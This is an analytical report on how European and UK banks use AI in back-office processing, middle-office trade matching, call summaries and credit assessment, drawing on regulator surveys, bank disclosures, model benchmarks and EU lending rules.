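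The workshops also allow an estimate of how many banks had moved beyond pilots. Ten participants used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB says they made up about 67% of the large banks with such systems "in production", meaning in live use, which implies about 15 banks in total. Ten participants used AI for fraud detection and made up about 26% of the banks with live systems, which implies about 38. The ECB's data for 2024 covered 110 banks, so roughly one in seven had live AI for credit scoring and one in three for fraud detection. These estimates are reconstructed from rounded percentages, but both shares are far below the "more than 90%" of banks that use AI.

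The supervisors chose the 13 banks from those that had reported using AI for these purposes, and the banks described their own systems. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI's impact on banking* against generalising the results to the whole sector. The finding on generative AI is also more than a year old, and some of these banks may well have adopted the technology since.

The EBA has mostly asked banks about AI in customer-facing processes. In one survey (EBA, 2025), 55% of banks used general-purpose AI (broadly, the large models behind generative tools) or agents in these processes, and fraud detection and customer support were among the most common uses. The EBA's *Special topic* reports an earlier survey in which around 40% of EU banks were using general-purpose AI. The questions were worded differently, so the rise from 40% to 55% isn't a reliable measure of growth. Fraud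 detection overlaps with back-office and compliance work, but neither figure shows how many banks use these models to process payments, check contracts or review KYC files.

### What British firms let AI agents do

The best evidence on the difference between assistance and automation comes from Britain. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026, is the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. It covers 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions on AI agents, 80% had deployed some.

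The regulators also asked how much the agents may do on their own. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the answers, shown here with an interpretation of what each means for staff:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | What probably remains for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | Every case |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | Exceptions, and perhaps a sample |
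| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | The cases that need approval |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% | Occasional checks |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. More than half of the firms with agents let at least some of them act within rules, so British firms have gone beyond drafting and summarising. Only about two of the 105 firms (2%) use agents with broad autonomy.

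Firms were particularly cautious about letting agents take the actions that matter most in a back office. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within 12 months, to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. An agent that prepares payments can still save labour, but the bank still needs a clerk to release them. Models can now do much more than firms allow, so the limit is probably firms' willingness to let agents act, which could change faster than firms could rebuild their systems.

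Use of AI in general has grown quickly. The share of firms using it was 58% in 2022, 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 86% in 2026, although the regulators caution that the mix of firms and the scope of the survey changed. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large models on which most generative AI runs, made up 17% of uses. The categories aren't identical, but a difference that large almost certainly reflects real growth.

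Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the systems, more than any other area. This gives the forecast only limited support, because the category combines payment clerks' work with developers' work, and DIGIT reports that coding agents and general productivity agents were the most common types. The figure also counts each system equally, so a firm with ten small tools in operations and one in customer service would appear to concentrate its AI in operations even if the customer service tool handled far more work.

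Of the firms that answered the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically. A firm that stops checking every case and looks only at exceptions needs that monitoring to find out when the software is wrongly closing files. These results don't separate banks from insurers and investment firms, so the figures for banks alone could be higher or lower.

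In November 2026 the German financial news site FinanzNachrichten reported, in *Banken* (2026), on a study by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group of how widely 26 banks use AI agents. All 26 are systemically important, either globally or in their own country, meaning their failure could damage the wider financial system. Such banks usually have larger technology budgets than a regional savings bank, so the study can't show how widely smaller lenders use agents. Consistent with the British results, a study by the German research institute HRI found that human control remains important where banks and insurers use agents, as described in IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026).

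### Are banks more efficient yet?

At the time of the January forecast, Jason Napier of UBS said that AI was already changing audit, law and consulting but that banks weren't yet more efficient. Napier blamed incomplete implementation, and in The Irish Times advised anyone still unconvinced about AI to spend more time trying the tools.

Nearly a year later, Napier's point about efficiency still seems right for the sector as a whole. ECB figures show that banks' costs rose by 2.3% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. AI could still have produced a small saving, since higher wages and technology spending may have offset it. A large saving would have been harder to offset. If AI had cut staff costs by 5%, total costs would have fallen by about 3%, so everything else would have had to push them up by about 5.5% to produce the recorded increase. However, the figures stop in March 2026,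 and banks may have made more progress since.

Many banks may not know how much they have saved. Singh and colleagues found that banks using AI reported faster processes and better customer service but had trouble putting a financial value on the benefits. ECB inspectors have repeatedly found that banks struggle to track the financial effect of their digital projects, and the ECB's November overview described what AI could do for banks but gave no figure for savings so far. This is a reason to treat the 30% efficiency gains that banks quoted to Morgan Stanley as estimates or targets until a bank shows how it measured them.

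Napier's explanation is partly out of date, because 85% of the large euro-area banks now use generative AI. But many are still working out how to use it at scale. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (July 2026) described the opportunity as "moving beyond isolated pilots". IT Finanzmagazin's *Banken machen bei KI Fortschritte* (2026) reports that German banks are building up their AI skills but struggle to connect the technology to their core systems, which hold the accounts and record the payments. Without that connection, generative AI can draft the note on the manufacturer's owners in seconds, but an analyst may still have to copy it into the customer's record by hand.

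Bank executives have become more willing to say that jobs will go. Bilanz's *Banken bereiten den Boden für massiven Personalabbau vor* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in June, quotes Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and Jane Fraser of Citigroup predicting job losses, though neither gave a measured saving. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered said the aim was not to cut costs but in some cases to replace "less valuable human capital" with financial capital and investment. He later apologised for the remark.

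## Back and middle office: processing, checking and settling transactions

Most of the job losses in the January forecast would have to come from the back and middle office, because risk management and compliance employ too few people. Software already does much of the work there. When a customer makes an ordinary transfer, or two traders' records of a deal match, computers usually handle the transaction from start to finish, which bankers call straight-through processing. Staff mostly deal with exceptions, which are transactions the software couldn't finish, and with requests that arrive by letter, email or phone.

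### What the staff do

In the back office, payment investigators trace late, missing or stalled transfers. Account maintenance staff change names, addresses and signatories, freeze accounts when a court orders it and close the accounts of customers who have died. Loan servicing staff collect instalments, reset interest rates and deal with early repayments. Complaints handlers use several systems to work out what happened to a customer, decide whether the bank was at fault and write the reply.

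The middle office works mainly on trades. Confirmation staff check that both sides recorded the same terms. Reconciliation staff compare records that should match, such as a bank's own list of its bonds and the list at the custodian, the firm that holds them. If the bank hedges the packaging manufacturer's interest-rate swap with another bank, the side that is losing money usually must give the other cash or bonds as security, and collateral staff agree the amount with the other bank every day. Other staff recalculate each trading desk's daily profit and compare it with the traders' own estimate. A difference they can't explain could come from a wrong price, a missing trade or a trader hiding a loss.

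### A payment that fails

Suppose the manufacturer sends $40,000 to a supplier in Brazil that has recently changed its name, so the name on the payment doesn't match the name on the account. (Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check that the names match before sending a euro transfer, which ordinary software can do, so this kind of failure is more likely on payments sent outside the euro area.) The table shows how the banks might resolve the case. The last column shows what current tools can do, not what any particular bank does.

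| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the mismatch | Software at the Brazilian bank stops the payment | The same |
| Ask what is wrong | A clerk there writes a message to the bank that passed the payment on | A model drafts the message and the clerk checks it |
| Pass the question back | Clerks at one or more banks in between forward it | Software sends it straight to the manufacturer's bank |
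| Find the original payment | A clerk reads the message and searches the bank's systems | An agent does both |
| Ask the customer | The clerk emails the manufacturer and waits | The agent sends the email and any reminders, but the manufacturer still has to answer |
| Correct the details | The clerk types the correction and a colleague approves it | The agent prepares the correction and a person approves it |
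| Pay the supplier | A clerk at the Brazilian bank releases the money | Software releases it if the details now match, and a clerk handles anything else |

Cases like this are slow. According to *It's time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025), by Swift, the cooperative whose network banks use to send each other payment messages, an average investigation takes 200 hours from start to finish. That is the same as in 2019, although the time to settle a normal cross-border payment has since fallen from 96 hours to 24. A case typically needs five to ten manual steps. More than 72% of the data fields in the cross-border messages are free text, so someone has to read them. A bank may also wait one to five days or more for another bank to tell it where a case stands.

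Clerks work on an investigation for very little of the 200 hours. Swift assumes that staff time costs $15 to $30 per investigation, which covers half an hour to an hour of work if an employee costs the bank $30 an hour. The rest of the time, clerks are waiting for an answer and working on other cases.

Exceptions still take up most of the staff's time, because other payments need almost none. Swift found that 1% to 3% of payments lead to an enquiry. At 2%, a bank that handles 100,000 payments a day would have 2,000 cases a day. If each took 45 minutes, the bank would need 1,500 hours of work a day, or about 200 people. Raising its straight-through rate, the share of payments that need no manual work, from 98% to 99% would halve the number of cases and reduce the staff needed to about 100.

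A bank can get that improvement without AI. Swift's Case Management software replaces free text with fixed fields, sends each enquiry directly to the bank that can answer it and issues reminders automatically. Swift expects it to shorten simple cross-border cases by 80%, but estimates that the saving in staff costs will equal only 16% of what banks now spend on investigations. Most of the time saved is probably waiting time, so a bank that announces "80% faster investigations" may need nearly as many investigators as before.

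All banks on the network will have to use the new system by November 2027, according to Swift's *Transforming exceptions and investigations* (2026). European banks will therefore probably need fewer payment investigators by 2030, even if they never buy an AI agent. Fixed fields also make the enquiries easier for AI to process, so it will be hard to tell how many job losses are due to AI and how many to better forms.

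Payment investigations are also too small to contribute much to the forecast. Swift (2025) estimates that the industry spends $1.6 billion a year on investigating delayed payments. Saving 16% of that would equal the wages of about 5,000 employees at $50,000 each. Even if the entire cost was wages and AI eliminated all of it, only 32,000 jobs would go worldwide, compared with the 212,000 in the January forecast. To reach that number, banks would have to make cuts across dozens of processes like this one, each with its own software and exceptions.

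### A trade whose two records disagree

Suppose an asset manager buys 10,000 shares through a broker and pays a bank to run its middle office. The asset manager recorded a price of €25.10 per share and the broker recorded €25.01, a difference of €900 on the whole trade.

Matching software compares the two records field by field. If they agreed, nobody would look at the trade, and the software would send it on for settlement, in which the shares and cash change hands. Because the prices differ, the software puts the trade in a queue. A middle-office clerk opens both records, finds the original order and the messages between the asset manager and the broker, and works out who typed the wrong price. If it was the broker, the clerk sends an email and waits for a correction. The software then compares the records again.

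Generative AI can read the order and the messages, suggest that the broker swapped two digits and draft the email. An agent can also send the email, follow up with the broker and run the comparison again. The clerk then only has to approve the explanation. If the asset manager's record was wrong, a careful bank would also have a person approve the correction, since it alters how much the client pays.

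BNP Paribas estimated in about 2017 that up to 30% of the trades it processed for asset managers failed straight-through processing because the two sides' data didn't match, according to Finextra's *BNP Paribas applies AI to alleviate trade matching delays*. The bank introduced a tool called Smart Chaser to predict which trades would be late and suggest an email for its middle-office staff to send. A 30% failure rate leaves far more room for automation than the 1% to 3% of payments that lead to enquiries, though BNP Paribas may have reduced its rate since then.

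Vendors now hope to sell software that automates more of the process. FF News' *Smartstream Introduces Agentic AI ‘Smart Agents’ for Investigations and Exceptions Handling* reports that Smartstream, which sells reconciliation software, has announced a preview of agents that it says can sort, investigate and resolve exceptions. A preview comes even earlier than a pilot, so the announcement is not evidence that banks have saved anything.

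Banks will soon have half as long to fix mismatches. On 11 October 2027, the EU, British and Swiss markets will start settling securities trades one business day after the deal instead of two (Toulon, 2026, *AI’s impact on operations has been brutally efficient*). Toulon thinks the change could help hiring at first, because some firms are less prepared than others, but will favour AI agents in the long run because they work quickly. It could therefore hide some of AI's effect on middle-office jobs until 2028 or so.

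Published results for reconciliation, collateral and daily profit checks are scarce. Collateral disputes resemble the mismatched trade, because two banks have calculated different amounts and someone has to find out why. Profit checks are harder to automate, because a model asked to explain an unexpected profit will usually produce something plausible, and the checker has to doubt plausible explanations, including the trader's. It seems safer for software to gather the prices and trades and for a person to decide when to close the query.

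### What European banks have measured

Several large European banks have published figures for AI in processing and customer service. Each bank produced its own figure.

| Bank | Task | Scale | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING | Preparing Dutch mortgage applications | About 50 specialists | Productivity gain of 10% to 15% |
| ING | Answering customers through chatbots and other self-service | Chatbots in seven countries | 43% fewer contacts reaching contact centres |
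| NatWest | Call summaries and replies to complaints | Retail bank | More than 70,000 hours saved |
| Barclays | Call summaries | More than 8 million calls | No saving given |
| Lloyds | More than 50 generative AI tools | Whole bank | About £50 million of "value" in 2025 |
| BNP Paribas | All uses of AI | Whole bank | €750 million in cost and revenue benefits expected in 2026 |
| Deutsche Bank | Technology projects and internal backlogs | Investment bank | Backlogs of months cleared in weeks |

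ING's mortgage assistant is the best evidence in the table because ING reports both a specific task and a productivity gain. It gathers and checks documents and moves cases between systems, according to Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process*, while ING says an employee makes the final decision on every application. DutchNews' *ING is first Dutch bank to use AI to check mortgage applications* (2026) gives the number of specialists, and Quartr's *ING Groep (INGA) Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026 summary* (2026) gives the productivity gain. If the gain applies to all 50, ING could process the same number of applications with about five or six fewer specialists.

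A gain of 10% to 15% is at most half the 30% that Morgan Stanley used in May. It is also below the 25% that Marnix van Stiphout, ING's chief operating officer, expected in some operations work, and he added that ING could use the freed time for growth and more complex tasks. But the gain could well be larger by now. ING reported it in March 2026, when the pilot took place, according to Computer Weekly, and the bank has since prepared a wider rollout. According to FF News, ING is adding agents step by step, including one kind that retrieves salary details and another that handles documents.

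The fall in contacts at ING is hard to interpret, although it looks more dramatic. ING Bank's *Annual Report 2025* credits improved digital services in general, including chatbots, so some of the fall would have happened without generative AI. The report gives the reduction as 43% for 2025 and 26% for 2024 but doesn't make the baseline clear. If each figure is relative to the previous year, contacts fell by 58% over the two years. If both use the same earlier baseline, contacts fell by only 23% during 2025.

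ING is also an example of how quickly operations can shrink. According to Quartr's summary, about a third of ING's workforce is under the chief operating officer, in departments that include payments, business support and customer checks, and the bank is cutting more than 1,000 operations jobs a year. ING has over 60,000 employees, so that is about 5% of its operations staff each year. At that rate, the cuts would total about 8% of the bank's whole workforce over five years, close to the January forecast, though ING is adding staff in other areas.

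However, most of the cuts planned for 2026 are outside payments. ING's reduction of about 1,250 operational roles will mainly affect customer research, the department that fights money laundering, according to NL Times' *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, 950 in the Netherlands* (2026). ING's plans support the forecast for central services as a whole, but they suggest that customer checks have more jobs to lose than payment processing, perhaps because ING automated much of its payment processing years ago.

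The other banks' figures are harder to convert into numbers of jobs. Lloyds expects more than £100 million of additional value in 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). The £50 million from 2025 would pay for 1,000 employees at £50,000 each, but "value" may also include extra revenue. PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026) reports that Lloyds also has 800 AI models live, but the number of models doesn't show how much work they do. BNP Paribas' €750 million, reported by S&P Global (2026), explicitly combines costs and revenue.

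Denis Roux, chief information officer of Deutsche Bank's investment bank, said that technology projects that used to take two years now take three to six months, but he declined to quantify the overall impact, according to Business Standard's *AI accelerating projects, clearing work backlogs*. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend taking banks' claims about AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition of adoption or way to gauge the return on it. Their caution seems right for most of the table but somewhat too strong for ING's mortgage figure.

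Two American banks have been more specific about operations jobs. Toulon reports that JPMorgan Chase said in May 2025 that it expected operations headcount to fall by about 10% over roughly five years, and that the executive who gave the figure would bet on a larger fall. The bank was discussing its consumer business, and its forecast covers only operations staff, whereas Morgan Stanley in January applied the same percentage to banks' entire workforces. BNY, a custodian bank, uses what it calls "digital employees" to validate payment instructions, including the name and destination of each payment, which is the check that failed in the Brazilian example. Toulon describes the bank's human operators as increasingly acting as supervisors.

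### Call summaries

After a customer calls a bank, the adviser usually spends some time typing notes. Generative AI can write the notes instead, which is one of the most widespread uses of AI in banking operations. This saves a lot of time but doesn't necessarily remove jobs.

NatWest's 70,000 hours come from NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow’s banking through technology*, and equal about 41 full-time employees at 1,700 working hours a year. City AM's *Natwest hikes dividend after profit hits post-financial crisis high* reports 90,000 hours a year saved by automated complaint responses, or about 53 employees. The two figures may cover different periods or parts of the bank, but both are small for a bank with more than 12,000 coders alone.

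*全球大行正“达成共识”*, a Chinese article by 董 based on a Bloomberg report, says Barclays used generative AI to summarise more than 8 million customer service calls in roughly four months. If each summary saved one minute, the total would be about 133,000 hours, the work of roughly 235 full-time staff over the same period. The article says the aim was efficiency, not job cuts.

Whether the minutes saved lead to job losses depends on how the bank organises the work. In a large call centre, an adviser who finishes one call sooner can take the next, so savings from hundreds of advisers add up. If calls take ten minutes including notes, saving a minute on each lets the centre handle the same number with 10% fewer advisers, which it can do by not replacing people who leave. A team of five complaints handlers that becomes 10% faster saves only half a job, which isn't enough to cut a post, so the team will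 probably answer complaints sooner instead.

Any job losses among advisers would also be weak evidence for the forecast about central services, because call-centre staff belong to the front office. Replying to complaints is closer to back-office work, but NatWest's figure of 70,000 hours covers both.

### Work already in Poland and India

European banks moved much of their standardised processing to cheaper countries long before generative AI. ING, for example, has shared service hubs in the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, the Philippines and Türkiye, and opened one in Madrid in November 2025. Toulon expects such locations, including Poland and India, to be among those AI affects most, because banks chose them for standard processes such as taking on new clients. He gives no figures for either country, but his reasoning is sound, because a bank has to write down a process in detail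 before a team abroad can follow it, and an AI agent needs the same instructions.

Suppose a Dutch bank moved 100 payment investigation jobs from Amsterdam to Manila in 2015. The loss would have appeared in Dutch statistics then. If AI now lets the bank run the Manila team with 60 people, 40 more jobs disappear and no European statistic changes. If the team were in Kraków, the loss would appear in Polish figures, though possibly under business services instead of banking.

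Press accounts of the January forecast don't make clear whether the 2.12 million employees include people outside Europe. Banks usually report their worldwide headcount, so the total probably includes staff in their own centres in India or the Philippines. If so, some of the 212,000 "European banking jobs" are in Asia. The total would not include workers at outside contractors, even those who process European payments.

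ING's cuts show how hard it is to tell which countries such losses fall in. Eurofound's *ING, Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2026), an entry in the EU agency's database of large job cuts, counts up to 950 Dutch job losses among the 1,250 worldwide. But NL Times says the two numbers only partly overlap, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of jobs ING is cutting outside the Netherlands.

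Automating a clerk's work saves a bank less in Poland and India, where wages are lower. Toulon says Anthropic's Claude is still cheaper than those clerks. That is probably true of running a model on a simple case, but less certain once the bank has paid for integration, testing and supervision. Roux says Deutsche Bank is watching its rising AI computing costs and using simpler models for routine tasks.

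### Old systems, poor data and rare errors

Large banks often run several generations of software at once, many inherited through mergers. When a business customer moves, an account maintenance clerk may have to change its address separately in the systems for current accounts, loans and cards. Deutsche Bank's private bank, which serves individuals and wealthy families, has 15 core banking systems, according to The Asian Banker's *Deutsche Bank plans 15-to-two core overhaul as banks quantify AI gains*.

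Old systems are a serious obstacle for software that needs a direct connection to each of them, but supporters of AI agents say agents can work across systems without one. PYMNTS's *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI* quotes a report that describes agents carrying out "multistep workflows across systems with limited human intervention". If an agent can operate the screens a clerk uses, the bank can use it without first replacing its core software. ING's mortgage assistant already moves cases between systems.

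This works well for copying data from one system to another, which takes up much of a clerk's day, but less well when the data is poor. If three systems hold three different addresses for the manufacturer, an agent can find the discrepancy in seconds but may be unable to determine which address is right. Someone has to ask the customer. If the agent picks one without checking and copies the wrong address into the other two systems, the records will agree and the mistake will be harder to find.

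Banks are also getting rid of the old systems. Deutsche Bank's private bank plans to go from 15 core systems to two, with testing in late 2026. Customers' products will move in stages from 2027, while the old and new systems run side by side. It will invest around €600 million in technology, operations and AI by 2028 and expects annual savings of about €300 million. ABN AMRO (2025) is also phasing out old systems, and NatWest reports in its *Annual results 2025* that it has already retired some. A clerk whose job is to keep 15 systems consistent will lose it when there are two, with or without AI. Deutsche Bank's savings target doesn't separate what it expects to save through AI from what it expects to save by running fewer systems.

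Replacing core systems can also create work. After Deutsche Bank moved its Postbank customers to new systems in 2022 and 2023, the customer service backlog grew so large that Germany's financial regulator appointed a monitor. If the next migration runs late, the bank may need its back-office staff longer than planned, and most of the savings would come close to 2030 or later.

Rare errors are a harder problem because a single one can cost more than thousands of correct cases save. A payment investigation takes $15 to $30 of staff time. If an agent closes cases alone and, in one of every 10,000, sends $200,000 to the wrong account and the bank can't recover it, the average loss is $20 a case, which cancels most or all of the saving. Few British financial firms let agents start payments, and the risk of such losses is a good reason for their caution.

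People make such errors too. In 2020 the American bank Citi accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, when it meant to pay them a small amount of interest, even though three people had checked the payment. A fair test would compare the agent's error rate with the clerks' on the same cases. A bank can do this during a pilot if it records both.

A bank could also limit the damage by letting an agent correct and release only payments below, say, $5,000, and sending larger ones to a clerk. The manufacturer's $40,000 payment would still need a clerk's approval, but the bank would need far fewer people if most of its failed payments were small.

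## Risk management: assessing borrowers and checking models

A credit officer who approves a bad loan may not find out for years, whereas a payments clerk who sends money to the wrong account usually finds out within days. By the time the loan fails, the bank may have made thousands more on the same reasoning. That delay makes it hard to judge whether software assesses borrowers well, and it is one reason supervisors watch risk management closely.

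Risk staff assess borrowers, limit how much the bank lends to any one company or industry, and watch existing loans for trouble. They also run stress tests, which estimate how much the bank would lose in, say, a deep recession. Model validators check the bank's models, including the rating model from the loan example, and must be independent of the people who built them.

### A loan file from accounts to approval

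When the packaging manufacturer asks for €2 million, a credit analyst collects its accounts, bank statements and a list of its existing debts, then copies the figures into a standard template. Suppose the firm's operations bring in €1.2 million of cash a year before loan payments, and it spends €200,000 of that on keeping its current machines running, which leaves €1 million. If payments on all its loans, including the new one, come to €800,000 a year, the firm has 1.25 times the cash it needs to make them.

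The analyst also tests a bad year. If cash from operations falls by 20%, to €960,000, only €760,000 is left after the spending on machines. The ratio drops to 0.95, and the firm can't make its payments from that year's cash. The analyst writes a credit memo with these results, a description of the firm's market and management, and a recommendation. The credit officer reads the memo, perhaps asks what happens if the largest customer leaves, and then decides.

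The analyst prepares the lending decision, the credit officer makes it, and someone more senior answers for it. Software can already do much of the preparation, and it can make the decision too if the bank lets it approve every loan that meets certain conditions. It can't answer for the decision, because a supervisor who wants to know why 500 borrowers went bankrupt will ask the chief risk officer. But one chief risk officer can answer for thousands of loans, so accountability protects very few jobs. The number of credit officers a bank needs depends mainly on whether a person has to make each decision.

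### What generative AI adds to credit scoring

Banks automated much of their consumer lending decades ago. A statistical model turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a probability of default, and the bank approves applicants whose risk is low enough. This works because the bank has records of which borrowers repaid many similar loans. Many newer scoring models use decision trees. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), these models predict so much better than simpler ones that lenders are unwilling to give them up.

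Company loans are harder to score because there are fewer of them, they differ more, and much of the useful information is in documents. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how generative AI can help without replacing the scoring model. The AI can copy figures from the borrower's accounts into the template, compare the borrower with its competitors and draft the credit memo. It can also find a contract's covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level. After the bank lends the money, the AI can summarise news about the borrower and draft monitoring notes.

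So the jobs most exposed to generative AI are those of people who prepare and monitor company loans, while consumer scoring has fewer jobs left to cut. This fits the ECB's workshops, where none of the 13 banks reported using generative AI for the scoring itself. Those banks said their older kinds of AI let them lend more and lowered default rates, as Singh and colleagues report, benefits that don't depend on employing fewer people.

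Some developers also use language models to explain a credit score in plain words. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a model can write a fluent explanation that has no basis in the score but may persuade people more than the correct one. An applicant might then try to fix a problem that had nothing to do with the refusal.

### Deutsche Bank's plan and other European examples

In October 2026, Deutsche Bank said it wanted to use AI to cut the time for "simple" corporate lending from weeks to a few minutes. Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, its technology chief, also expected decisions on loans to multinationals to take a few weeks instead of several months, according to finews.ch's *Deutsche Bank will mit KI die Kredite sehr viel schneller bearbeiten* (2026).

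The two targets will probably affect staff differently. Nobody can read a loan file properly in a few minutes, so for simple loans either software will decide or a person will confirm its decision at a glance. A few weeks gives analysts and credit officers plenty of time to work on a multinational's loan, so AI is more likely to assist them.

As with payment investigations, much of the time saved is probably waiting time, so the reduction in labour will be smaller. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank handles 10,000 simple loans a year at eight hours each, which takes about 47 full-time employees. If software decides 70% of them and the harder 30% take ten hours each, the bank needs about 18. That is 62% fewer staff, even though going from weeks to minutes cuts the time for a decision by more than 99%. The effect on Deutsche Bank's staffing will also depend on how many loans it counts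 as simple.

Deutsche Bank's risk managers seem to support the change. In McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, the bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, says that AI agents can now handle processes once too complex to automate. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, adds that credit reviews that once took days "could be completed in near real time". Deutsche Bank (2026) has also helped Google Cloud design an agent for financial research, which Google plans to offer to other financial firms. Smaller lenders may therefore get similar tools without paying to build them.

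Other European lenders have published less specific figures. Cofinpro, a German consultancy, found that 87% of banks in its survey already use AI in lending, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI im Kreditgeschäft* (2026). *Studie* (2026), a press release about the survey, says that 77% expect AI to speed up their processes by a double-digit percentage, which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. IT Finanzmagazin's *Datenanalyse beschleunigt digitale Kreditentscheidungen bei der ING* (2026) describes Instant Lending, a product that ING's German business is working on with the software firm Fino digital. ING's Dutch mortgage assistant is still the better evidence because the bank has reported an actual productivity gain, of 10% to 15%, rather than an expected one.

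The most useful figures on monitoring existing loans come from China Merchants Bank. The bank said its AI raised warnings 45 days earlier than its conventional process and that employees adopted 68% of the AI's findings, The Asian Banker reports. Earlier warnings can save a bank a lot of money, since it can ask for more collateral while the borrower still has some to give. The effect on jobs is less clear, because employees presumably had to review the other 32% of findings before rejecting them, and a system that finds more problems gives them more to investigate.

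### How language models do in tests

Several recent studies test language models on credit files or similar documents. They suggest that the models greatly reduce drafting time but make mistakes that take a lot of work to find.

*Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares how long credit professionals and AI systems take to write one part of a credit report, the analysis of non-financial matters such as management and competition. The professionals estimated that they spend about 32 minutes on it per company. A single agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took 12 seconds. A second system took 92 seconds because six agents first argued for and against the borrower, but five professionals rated its reports higher than the single agent's.

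The study covered only three South Korean companies, and the times of 12 and 92 seconds don't include the time a person needs to check the report. If checking takes ten minutes, the system with six agents saves about 20 minutes instead of 30. The professionals rated how reliable and useful the reports seemed, and those ratings don't establish that the reports were right.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks models' answers on 188 test cases built from artificial US mortgage files. Each case has a list of bank transactions and a question that a loan officer might ask, such as which deposits count as large. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that penalises both wrong items and missing ones. It got 97% on yes-or-no questions but only 72% when it had to list transactions.

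Gemini included at least one wrong transaction in its answers to 37% of the list questions, but it almost never left out a right one. Wrong inclusions are better for a lender than omissions, because an analyst can strike an item off a list faster than search a bank statement for a missing transaction. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in each item and kept only those with the highest rating, its overall score rose to 83.6%.

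Other errors were more worrying. A third of the mistakes the researchers examined came from misreading what a transaction was, and more than a quarter came from accepting amounts that didn't match. When Gemini got a question wrong on one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong on a second set as when its first answer was right. So a bank can't rely on running the same model twice and comparing the answers, because the model will often repeat its mistake.

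The models also showed bias based on names. When asked which deposits might come from abroad, the seven models picked 74% of those from people or firms with non-English names and 16% of those from people or firms with English names, although nothing else in the description suggested a foreign source. A lender that used these answers could ask some customers for more paperwork because of their names.

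A low error rate per statement can still leave many documents with an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos about 30 listed companies. Like credit memos, these draw on company accounts. The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the company's official documents. Fewer than 2% of the claims contradicted those documents, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim.

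That is partly because the memos are long. Claude's contained about 50 claims each, and 1.28% of the claims were wrong. If those errors had been spread randomly, 47% of its memos would have had at least one, compared with the actual 41%. The same calculation for OpenAI's Codex gives 68%, but the actual figure was 37% because its errors were clustered in fewer memos. An analyst who finds one mistake in a Codex memo should probably check the rest line by line.

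Some of the errors would matter in a credit decision. The agents sometimes confused operating cash flow with free cash flow, which is what remains after investment. In the manufacturer's file, that mistake would raise the ratio from 1.25 to 1.5 and make the loan look much safer. Codex also stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. Checking 50 claims at 30 seconds each takes 25 minutes, so a full check could use up much of the time saved on drafting. Human analysts make mistakes too, but the study did not compare the agents' memos with any written by people.

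Banks can prevent some of these errors by letting ordinary software do the arithmetic. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026), in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, tested this approach on 17 bank presentations, five of them for credit decisions. Fixed code calculated every ratio, and the system rejected any number in the text that did not come from that code. With this help, a small language model scored 8.5 to 16.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than with a short prompt alone, and roughly matched a much stronger model without help.

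Other AI models graded the 17 presentations. The lenient ones rated nine or ten ready to send unchanged, while the three strictest rated none ready. The test also began after someone had collected the financial data, so it can't show how often a model copies the wrong figure from the accounts. An error in the initial €1.2 million, for example, would make the results wrong even if the arithmetic were correct.

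Newer models have overtaken the ones used in all of these tests, so error rates have probably fallen. A bank would still need to measure error rates on its own files before it stopped checking every memo.

### Do the rules require a person for every loan?

European law generally requires banks to have someone accountable for credit decisions and gives individual borrowers a right to reach a person, but it lets software make many of those decisions.

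| Rule | Loans it covers | Does a person have to decide each one? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Requirements Directive and EBA guidelines | All | No, but independent control staff must oversee how the bank decides |
| German second-vote rule | Most business loans by German banks | In practice yes, except for loans the bank classes as low-risk |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Loans to individuals | No, if an exception applies and the applicant can ask for a person |
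| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer loans | Only when the consumer asks |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | AI credit scoring of individuals | No, but trained people must oversee the system |

The Capital Requirements Directive requires control functions to be independent but sets no minimum headcount, and the EBA's guidelines on internal governance add only that these functions need enough qualified staff. *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), by the consultancy Advisense, explains that the EBA's separate guidelines on lending already set requirements for automated models used in credit decisions, including for data quality and validation. These requirements imply that banks can automate such decisions.

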